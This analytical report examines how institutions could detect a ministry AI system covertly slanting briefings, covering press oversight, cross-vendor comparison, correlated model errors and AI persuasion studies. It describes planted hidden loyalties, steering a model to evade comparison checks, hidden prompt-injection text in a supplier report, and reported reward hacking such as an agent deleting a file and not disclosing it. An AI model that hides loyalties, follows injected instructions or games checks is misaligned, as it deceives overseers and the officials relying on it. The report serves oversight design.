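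ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, examined how German supervisors had handled Wirecard's accounts. Its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) found that the panel responsible for examining company accounts had missed warnings in the international media and had not selected Wirecard's accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017. BaFin could have requested an examination in that period, but did not. An examination was already under way when the press raised serious allegations about Wirecard's partner business in early 2019, but the supervisors didn't extend it to that business until October. BaFin's accounting team was unaware of some relevant articles, even ones that preceded steep falls in the share price.

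Confidentiality rules and unclear responsibilities explain part of the failure. Cost pressure and lost expertise do not, since ESMA also found that both bodies had enough staff, who were highly skilled. Sven Giegold, then a German member of the European Parliament, pointed out that ESMA's review did not cover the short-selling ban or the charges against journalists. The investors' association Better Finance (2020) complained that BaFin's only apparent response to the newspaper's 2019 investigation was legal action against the paper.

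Adding legal costs to Besley and Prat's model shows how legal threats can silence outlets that bribes alone could not. Suppose that publishing the story about the ministry's briefings has expected legal costs of £250,000. A sole publisher would then gain only £50,000, so buying all ten outlets' silence would cost £500,000 instead of £3 million. An outlet that expected the other nine to publish would lose £220,000 by joining them, so it might keep quiet without any payment. Large newspapers can bear such costs more easily than small ones, and the Financial Times continued its reporting.

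The sceptics can fairly count Wirecard as a success for the press, since the truth came out despite the regulator's efforts. But the company collapsed more than five years after the first articles, and by then the health minister would have signed the ten-year contract. Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* reports that about 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion.

The courts have taken longer still. Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, has been on trial since December 2022. He denies guilt and says the partner business was real and others stole its profits. In September 2026, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026), the presiding judge said the trial had produced no sign that the business existed. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date for the verdict.

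### When a local newspaper closes

Famous exposures show what the press can do, but not how much difference it makes in an ordinary year. Many American local newspapers have closed, and the interest rates on bonds sold by the local governments they covered offer a way to measure that difference, because investors want higher interest from a government they trust less.

*Financing dies in darkness* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) found that local governments' borrowing costs rose by 5 to 11 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) after a newspaper closed. For an average bond issue of $65 million over about ten years, an increase of ten basis points adds about $650,000 to the cost.

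A declining town might lose its newspaper and its investors' confidence for the same reason, so the researchers tested for this in three ways:

- They compared each county that lost a newspaper with a neighbouring county that had a similar population and its own newspaper. Borrowing costs rose by 7.3 basis points more in the county with the closure.
- They compared counties that had few newspapers with counties that had many. A closure raised costs by 10.3 basis points where there were few and had no significant effect where there were many.
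- They used the spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers. Its arrival raised the chance of a closure by about ten percentage points but had no obvious direct effect on government bonds. Closures linked to it raised borrowing costs by four to six basis points.

After a closure, county government employees' share of all wages in the county also rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about $1.4 million in the median county, and the deficit rose by about $53 per resident.

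In counties with many newspapers, losing one had no measurable effect, but in counties with only a few it did, which is good evidence for the value of redundancy. Gao and colleagues also found that the effect was more than twice as large in states whose capital is far from their economic centre, a distance that earlier research associates with poorer government. Newspapers may therefore matter most where other checks are weak, provided those checks don't act against them, as a judge did in Peru.

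These effects are modest, and the study measures waste and investors' worries, with no sign that anyone was covertly steering these governments. The effect was about as large in states with high internet use as elsewhere. Gao and colleagues note that online outlets of the period mostly passed on news that others had gathered. AI systems that summarise the news likewise depend on someone having attended the council meeting.

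### Fewer people who could talk

Pinchi Pinchi and Gill could supply evidence because Montesinos and Wirecard needed staff. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could remove this protection. Even dictators have had to rely on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order or expose a plan. With sufficiently capable AI, a leader could replace these people with systems loyal only to the leader. A small group could even develop weapons without employing anyone who might blow the whistle.

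Forethought addresses the seizure of whole states using AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. Slanting a ministry's briefings requires much less. Without AI, someone who wanted forty-eight slanted briefings would have to get the officials who drafted them to cooperate, or at least give them instructions they might find odd. With AI, one engineer could alter the system, and the officials would still believe its drafts were fair.

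The Peruvian case gives a very rough idea of the difference. Montesinos dealt with about 1,600 people. If all of them were in his network for its last three years, there was one decisive leak in 4,800 person-years. At that rate, three people who steered the ministry for four years would have about a 1 in 400 chance of being exposed by one of their own. A single case is a poor basis for an estimate, and most of the 1,600 had no access to the tapes and had good reason to fear prosecution. But even if the true rate were ten times higher, the chance would be only about 1 in 40.

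People who took no part in wrongdoing can also expose it. Gill was not part of the fraud, and he leaked because of what he had learned in his job. Automation removes people like him, as well as accomplices who might talk. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that AI may also take over the work of the journalists and civil servants who keep power in check.

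Software can leave better evidence than people do. An official who slants a briefing may never write down why, but an AI system can log every document it retrieves and every draft it produces. Its operators may unintentionally keep records as incriminating as those that brought down Montesinos, who kept his for his own purposes. Investigators can also copy the system and question it thousands of times. For example, they could swap the two suppliers' names in the ministry's files and see whether the briefings still favour the incumbent, which would show that the system is responding to the supplier's name rather than its record. A reporter with a copy could publish the results without asking readers to trust an anonymous source.

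Forethought recommends that AI developers have their models, training data and training code audited for secret loyalties. These records help only if they still exist and someone outside the scheme can get access to them. A supplier could delete the logs after thirty days or call the model a trade secret, and a well-hidden loyalty might not show up in a simple test like swapping names. The ministry can address the first two problems by writing a contract that requires the supplier to keep the logs and deposit a copy of each version of the system with an outside body. If it doesn't, the loss of potential whistleblowers probably matters more than the gain in evidence, because a reporter would again need an insider to smuggle the material out.

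Reporters would also need the means to analyse it. Hadshar suggests giving investigative journalists, legislatures and courts access to the most capable AI models, so that the executive does not have sole access to them. A small newsroom could then search 100,000 logged drafts for a pattern that its staff would not have time to find by hand.

### News that an AI assistant cannot read

A newspaper might publish the story, and the minister's officials might still not see it if they rely on AI systems for information. Many news organisations block crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI systems, because they don't want AI companies to use their work without paying. Suppliers and political parties don't have that reason to block them.

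Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* describes what may be an early example. In the last week of Japan's election campaign in February 2026, the post's author and Sho Miyazaki asked AI models to advise 36,300 invented voters of varying gender, region and political views on which party to support. They used GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and the older GPT-4o Mini, and later repeated the basic experiment with the newest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

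Voters' policy positions affected the models' recommendations most. Changing a voter's position on a single issue moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing gender or region moved them by only 0.5 to 7 points. But the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, which holds about 0.9% of the seats in the lower house, to voters with left-wing views. Several other parties held similar positions on the issues in the experiment, so simply matching voters to parties by policy should have spread the recommendations among them.

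The Japanese Communist Party publishes a daily newspaper, Akahata, which is free to read online and looks much like an ordinary newspaper. The party's website was among the sources the models cited most. Researchers asked the models to sort thirty web addresses into news and public relations. The models always identified the major newspapers and broadcasters correctly, but they often classified the party's site as independent journalism. Meanwhile, Japan's main national newspapers had restricted crawlers, and two had sued the AI company Perplexity.

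Free Systems attributes the skewed advice partly to this difference in access, which is plausible but unproven. The experiment varied the voters but not what the models could read, so the party's clear positions or the models' earlier training might explain the result equally well. A better test would give the same models access to the blocked newspapers and check whether their recommendations spread across more parties. The voters were also invented, and nobody knows how many real voters would have taken the advice.

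Suppose a paywalled newspaper reveals that the health ministry's incumbent supplier has been understating its outages, and the supplier posts a denial on its own website. An official who asks an AI assistant about the supplier's reliability might get only the denial. Officials also hear news from colleagues, television and opposition politicians, so a front-page scandal would probably reach them anyway. But they might miss a careful report in a trade magazine, which is where the Horizon scandal first came to light.

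BaFin's accounting team, working without AI, missed important articles about Wirecard that an assistant with access to the press might have found. The ministry could pay newspapers and trade magazines to let its system search their archives, which would cost very little compared with a ten-year contract. It should also have the system list the publications it cannot read, because an official who sees no bad news about a supplier will otherwise tend to assume there is none.

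## Rival AI vendors

A ministry that doubts its AI system can buy a second one from a competing developer. Sceptics expect this competition to help because an institution can compare how different vendors' systems answer the same question. They also expect vendors to have a reason to expose one another's faults, since a ministry that loses confidence in one product may buy another.

### Comparing two briefings

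Suppose vendor A's system writes the monthly briefings on the patient-records contract and has a hidden loyalty to the incumbent supplier. The ministry could check it with vendor B's system as follows:

1. Officials give B's system the original files and the same instructions. They don't show it A's briefing or search results, which could pass the slant on.
2. Each system writes a briefing and lists the documents it used.
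3. A simple program picks out every document that one system used and the other left out.
4. An official reads those documents and judges which supplier each one favours.

Nothing in B's system favors the incumbent, so it may well put the regional evaluation on its first page. The official can then ask why A's system ranked it eleventh.

One such difference proves little, because two honest systems will often choose different documents. Over a year, though, honest differences should help each supplier about equally often. Suppose the systems differ in twenty evaluations, and A's choice helps the incumbent in sixteen of them. If each difference were equally likely to help either supplier, a split at least that lopsided would occur only about 1.2% of the time. Either system could be at fault, since B's might be loyal to the rival, but the official can read the twenty evaluations to find out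 which.

The check fails if both systems share a bias, which could happen without collusion. Developers train their models on much of the same public internet, where the incumbent may have posted hundreds of favourable case studies and hospitals hardly any complaints. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer short, confident summaries, both systems may learn to leave out long evaluations with awkward findings. Or B's developer may have trained its model on text that A's model wrote. In all these cases the two lists would match, and officials would trust the briefings more. Someone steering A's system could exploit this by having it omit only the kinds of document that other vendors' systems tend to omit.

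### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In a set of 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, models picking at random among the wrong answers would have agreed a third of the time. The 71 models tested agreed 60% of the time on average. In another set, where most questions had ten options, random picking would have given 12.7% agreement, and the 349 models tested averaged 42.3%.

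Buying from a different company made little difference. After allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often than other pairs in the first set and about seven points more in the second. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, whichever company had built them. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so a ministry that bought both would have received nearly the same opinion from each. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

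Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at all the answers, including correct ones. Two good models will often agree simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement they would expect from independent models. If the models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and each question has k options, then in simplified form:

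expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

For example, two independent models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions should agree on about 65% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

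Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. A ministry would naturally want to buy the two best systems, but these are likely to make more similar mistakes than two weaker ones.

Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One of Alibaba's larger Qwen models marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of the answers from one of Meta's Llama models, although the Llama model was more accurate. The ministry should therefore have B's system write its own briefing rather than grade A's.

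Comparing models' agreement with random picking can overstate how much the models have in common, however. Some questions have a wrong answer that tempts nearly everyone, so even models with nothing in common would often choose it. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about excess agreement can change drastically with the choice of baseline and with the models and questions tested. This matters a lot for explaining why models agree, but less for the ministry, because if two systems make the same error for any reason, it has one check where it thought it had two.

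Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten sets of questions, using a stricter baseline that accounted for how likely other models were to choose each wrong answer. They still found shared mistakes beyond chance, including between models from different companies. To predict which pairs would fail together, they measured how alike the models' answers to unrelated open-ended questions were. They did this with a file-compression program, which can shrink two texts further when they have patterns in common. The least similar pairs shared about half as many mistakes beyond chance as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167 on a scale with a maximum of 1). Comparing the meanings of the answers did not help identify pairs that shared fewer mistakes.

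A ministry could use this method to choose its second vendor, but even the least similar pairs shared some mistakes. The overall association was fairly weak, and nobody has tested whether it holds for briefings.

### Forecasts and votes

Ministers also need forecasts, such as an estimate of how long a tender would delay the new system. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The three models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together.

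These high correlations partly reflect how the study defines an error, as the forecast minus the outcome, because the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Suppose half the questions turn out "yes", and two forecasters guess at random around 50%, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.86. The three models' forecasts may well be related, but the correlations between their errors are not enough to show it.

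*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) avoids most of this problem by recording only whether each forecaster was right or wrong. Ten copies of the same model had an average correlation of about 0.68. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) = 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

Here N is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation. A market of ten such copies was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy. Running the same system several times is therefore a poor substitute for buying a different one.

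Adding different models and taking a vote may not work either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The majority answer of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet on 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer.

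For the ministry, a result that only one system produces is therefore worth checking. If three systems leave out the regional evaluation and a fourth includes it, a majority vote would omit it again, but an official who reads every document on which the systems differ would find it. The official would also have to read many documents that turn out not to matter.

All these studies measure ordinary mistakes on questions with known answers. A hidden loyalty differs because somebody has to plant it, and planting the same one in two companies' models would be much harder than planting it in one. High error correlations are therefore a stronger reason to expect that comparing models will miss drift than that it will miss a hidden loyalty.

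### Models that cheat at different rates

Models can share many mistakes and still behave very differently. In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026), an American AI security company, launched a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent passes its checks without properly doing the job. The ministry's system would be reward hacking if it wrote whatever officials send back least often.

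Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated work environments and five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
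| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The test is small, so small differences between models mean little. For example, Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. Training on similar data has clearly not given all models the same dispositions, so a second system has a reasonable chance of lacking the first one's bad tendencies.

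Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the company's name is again a poor guide. A ministry would need to look up the exact model it is buying, and do so again after each update.

No single vendor is best at everything. Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an AI in material it will read. The incumbent could try this on the ministry by adding invisible text to its quarterly report, instructing any AI that reads it to rank the report first. If only one of the ministry's two systems followed the instruction, their briefings would differ.

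Models from all the leading developers still cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and all five tried to get around the rules. Gray Swan has published its results for each environment, so researchers could check whether models tend to cheat in the same ones.

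Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a reason not to offend them. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

### What rivals can find out about each other

Any vendor can test a competitor's public model for faults to advertise. Vendors are therefore better placed than Gentzkow and Kamenica's drug companies, which could not publish results about each other's products.

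According to OpenAI, it and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models in the summer of 2025, and both published what they found. Anthropic reported worrying behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users asked for help with misuse. It also judged that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as its own models, which suggests the report was not purely marketing. But both companies had agreed to the exercise, so it is weak evidence of what an unfriendly rival would look for or publish.

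The tests also found that every model tested from both companies, except o3, was sycophantic to some degree, meaning it told users what they seemed to want to hear. Neither company could gain much by advertising this fault in the other's models.

A planted loyalty would be harder for a rival to find. In a post for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams of auditors to discover it. The teams that succeeded had access to the model's weights and training data. The team that could only ask the model questions failed, and a rival vendor usually has no more access than that.

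The ministry's task is easier in one important respect, because it only has to see whether two briefings on the same contract use different evidence, whereas those auditors had to work out what the hidden goal was. The ministry has to ask Vendor B for the comparison, since B has neither the ministry's files nor the customised version of A's system that the ministry uses.

### Whether offices use different models

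Even if the ministry never compares vendors, the opposition or the audit office might use a different one. How likely this is depends on market shares. If two offices choose vendors independently, the chance that they pick the same one is the sum of the squared market shares. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, that is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38%. The chance that a ministry, an opposition party and an audit office all choose different vendors is only 18%. These shares are invented, but offices will often share a vendor in any market with three or four large ones.

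Dillingham and colleagues argue that something similar is happening in the American government. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, signed agreements letting agencies use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Congressional offices largely use the same commercial products as the public. Staff in both branches ask these systems for background research, summaries of bills and first drafts of memos. Dillingham and colleagues worry that a developer could gain a great deal of power by slanting all of this material slightly in one direction.

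Their argument is plausible, but they do not tally which offices use which model for which work. The same facts also make cross-checking easier. Agencies can already buy from three competing developers, and because many officials use public models, outside researchers can test those models without permission. However, officials may not actually compare them. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution said in IT Brew's *The federal government keeps making AI partnerships. Now what?* that she had not seen clear guidance from the administration on integrating AI into agencies.

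Setting up a second system is expensive, even if each extra briefing costs little. The ministry would have to connect it to confidential files, get it through a security review and train staff to use it. An office may also have less variety than it thinks, because many software companies build their products on another developer's model. Two research tools from different sellers could both run on Claude. A ministry can avoid this by requiring every supplier to name the model its product uses and to give notice before changing it.

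### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon has gone further than most institutions in treating a vendor's influence over its model as a danger. It began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and in September it insisted on the right to use the model for "all lawful uses". According to court papers described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

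The talks broke down, and in March 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

The government argued that it could not rely on a model whose maker might decide what it would refuse to do. Claude had declined some requests from government users, and the government and Anthropic had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Pentagon official Emil Michael welcoming the prospect that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

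Anthropic replied that Congress wrote these laws to deal with hostile actors such as foreign saboteurs, and that the company had stated its restrictions openly and applied them in good faith. It also argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety and had not given it a proper chance to respond.

Two courts have reached different results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation. The law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and Lin found it did not apply to a company enforcing its contract. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she described the government's record justifying its actions as "slim".

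On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two to one. The law behind it also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's speech. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the law and that any contractor who refused a secretary's demands would now risk being labelled a national security threat.

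On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The California injunction and the designation under the other law both remain in force, so contractors must still keep Claude out of the Pentagon work that the designation covers.

The case shows that a government can act against a vendor's influence, but Anthropic exerted its influence openly. The company had published its restrictions, and users noticed them when Claude refused requests. A system that slants briefings still delivers them, so its users get no such warning. The appeals court's test would not help identify such a system either. As National Law Review points out, the test could cover any supplier able to push out software updates, including ordinary software companies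 with no loyalty to anyone.

The dispute also shows how hard it is to leave a vendor. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" instead of facing the delay, expense and uncertainty of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. Yet the government kept using its own version of Claude after the designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Contractors have to find out where other companies' software uses Claude, and some may drop Anthropic's products altogether to be safe.

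Removing Claude also leaves the Pentagon with one fewer system to compare. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four leading developers, including Anthropic. The other three have now seen that a developer that refuses a customer's terms can lose that customer's business.

Dillingham and colleagues warn that developers competing for government contracts might slant their models toward the executive branch without being asked. They give no example of an AI company doing this. If several did, comparing their models would reveal little about the slant, because all would be trying to please the same customer. The executive branch would have no incentive to look for it, so Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team, with legal authority to test the models that government offices use.

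## How far AI can change officials' minds

A slanted briefing that nobody exposes still has to persuade its readers. AI persuasion experiments from 2025 and 2026 weaken the case that ministers would be hard to persuade, although almost none of them involved officials. Sceptics base that case on political scientists' repeated finding that campaign messages barely change how people vote.

### Why campaigns rarely change votes

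The finding that most political messages barely change attitudes or votes is usually called "minimal effects". *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) provides some of the best evidence for it. The paper combines 40 field experiments on how American campaigns' mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising affected voters, and adds nine new experiments run with a national canvassing organisation. In general elections, the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero in both sets.

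These results can't be due to campaigns persuading people but cancelling each other out, which is how critics explained the findings of earlier minimal-effects research. The campaigns contacted voters chosen at random, and their opponents couldn't target replies at those voters alone.

Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that, close to a general election, voters have already heard the arguments they care to remember and rely mostly on party labels for the rest. The exceptions fit this explanation. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and on ballot measures, where there was no party label. They also persuaded people many months before a general election, but that effect faded before anyone voted. A brief from the Scholars Strategy Network (2017) describes a canvassing group that ran early experiments to find persuadable voters. In one state, targeting voters this way gained the group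 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing them from polls, past experience and intuition.

Political advertising also has little effect on opinions. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved viewers' opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Attack and promotional advertisements had similar effects, and supporters of both parties responded about equally. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* later corrected errors in the paper without changing its conclusions. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also found that advertisements shown more than 1.1 million times had only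 a small effect on vote shares.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) offers an explanation that would cover officials as well as voters. He argues that people are much less gullible than most of us think. They compare a claim with what they already believe, look at the reasons for it, and ask whether the speaker is competent and means them well. When they get it wrong, they more often reject something true than accept something false. The health ministry's briefings might still pass these checks, because every sentence in them is true and the AI system has no visible stake in the contract.

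Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that AI did not have the outsized effects people predicted for the 2024 elections, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. But by Kalla and Broockman's reasoning, any persuader should do worst in a general election.

### The 2025 forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interest. Both predictions can be tested against later evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think chance limits what any amount of skill can achieve at these tasks, and that trained people are already close to that limit.

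Narayanan and Kapoor insist on testing whether AI can persuade people to act against their self-interest, because in many persuasion tests the subjects lose nothing by being persuaded. In others, people gave a £20 bonus to charity, which they might have been willing to do anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that their prediction is imprecise about minor human limitations such as impatience, which later turned out to matter.

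### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models in 2025. Each model argued for a position on a political issue, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

A conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by about 9 points, and about 40% of that effect remained a month later. A 200-word message by the same model shifted opinions by 6.1 points, which is probably a better guide to the effect of a briefing that a minister reads without replying.

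The researchers randomly instructed the models to use different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values, or providing facts and evidence. Providing facts and evidence worked best, making models 27% more persuasive than those simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

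Extra training also made chatbots more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least twelve possible replies and sent the one the second model scored highest. This made a small, freely downloadable model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A contractor could therefore make a ministry's system more persuasive without the resources of a leading AI company.

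The more persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more false claims. For example, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% otherwise. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. Fact-checkers might catch a persuader that made such errors, but someone steering a ministry could stick to true claims and probably lose little persuasiveness.

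### AI against debaters and canvassers

These experiments did not compare the models with human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did so in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes with a human or an AI model that argued for one of ten British policies. They were not told whether they were chatting with a human or an AI.

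The best human persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies they expected to argue best and were paid for about eight hours of research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

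| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in listeners' views (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI moved people by about 13 points relative to those who chatted with an AI about something non-political. The average campaign advertisement moved people by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which would be a little over 1 point on the scale used here. The comparison is rough, since a long chat about a policy gives a persuader far more to work with than an advertisement about a famous politician.

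During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but any gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to about the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no longer more persuasive than the debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners could barely tell when their partner was making false claims.

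A ministry could apply this remedy by limiting how much an AI system may write, but the slower AI was still as persuasive as a champion debater. Shorter briefings also leave out more of what is in the files.

In the fourth experiment, AI and canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers.

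These effects mostly wore off. When the researchers surveyed people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

### When people notice the persuader

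People may also learn to discount an AI that misleads them. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, using a ten-question quiz that paid for correct answers. Some people took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the correct answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The human persuaders also earned money for succeeding.

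When their partner argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers followed Claude 45.7% of the time and human partners 35.4% of the time. They answered 55.1% of the questions correctly when Claude argued for the wrong answer, compared with 70.2% for people who took the quiz alone.

Claude's lead over humans shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed humans, with right and wrong answers combined. Claude's success rate fell by about one point per question, which would leave a lead of about four points by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80% confident of the correct answer while Claude argued against it later followed it 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. The same experience with a human partner made no difference. A follow-up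 with another model, DeepSeek v3, showed a similar decline, although DeepSeek was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall.

It is encouraging for the sceptics that quiz takers could catch Claude arguing for wrong answers, but they could do so only because they already knew some of the right ones. A minister couldn't catch the ministry's AI system this way if its briefings contained no false sentences. The system could also be honest about everything except the patient-records contract, whereas Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

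In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a persuasive chatbot about a policy. Without any warning, the chatbot shifted their views by 12.6 points. Labelling it as an AI made no real difference (13.1 points), probably because nearly everyone had already realised that it was one. The shift fell to 6.3 points in a third group, which saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

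Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that such a warning depends on what the operator reports. Someone who had planted a hidden loyalty would not report it, and if the slant came from drift, there would be no instructions to report. A losing bidder might still warn the minister that the briefings are slanted. If that worked as well as the warning in the experiment, about half of the slant's effect would remain despite the warning.

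### What remains of the forecast

In the 2026 experiments, AI beat trained persuaders at changing opinions and at raising small sums for charity, which contradicts any general claim that it can't. The experiments don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction. Respondents lose nothing by agreeing with a policy in a survey, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected the kind of test in which people give away part of a £1 bonus.

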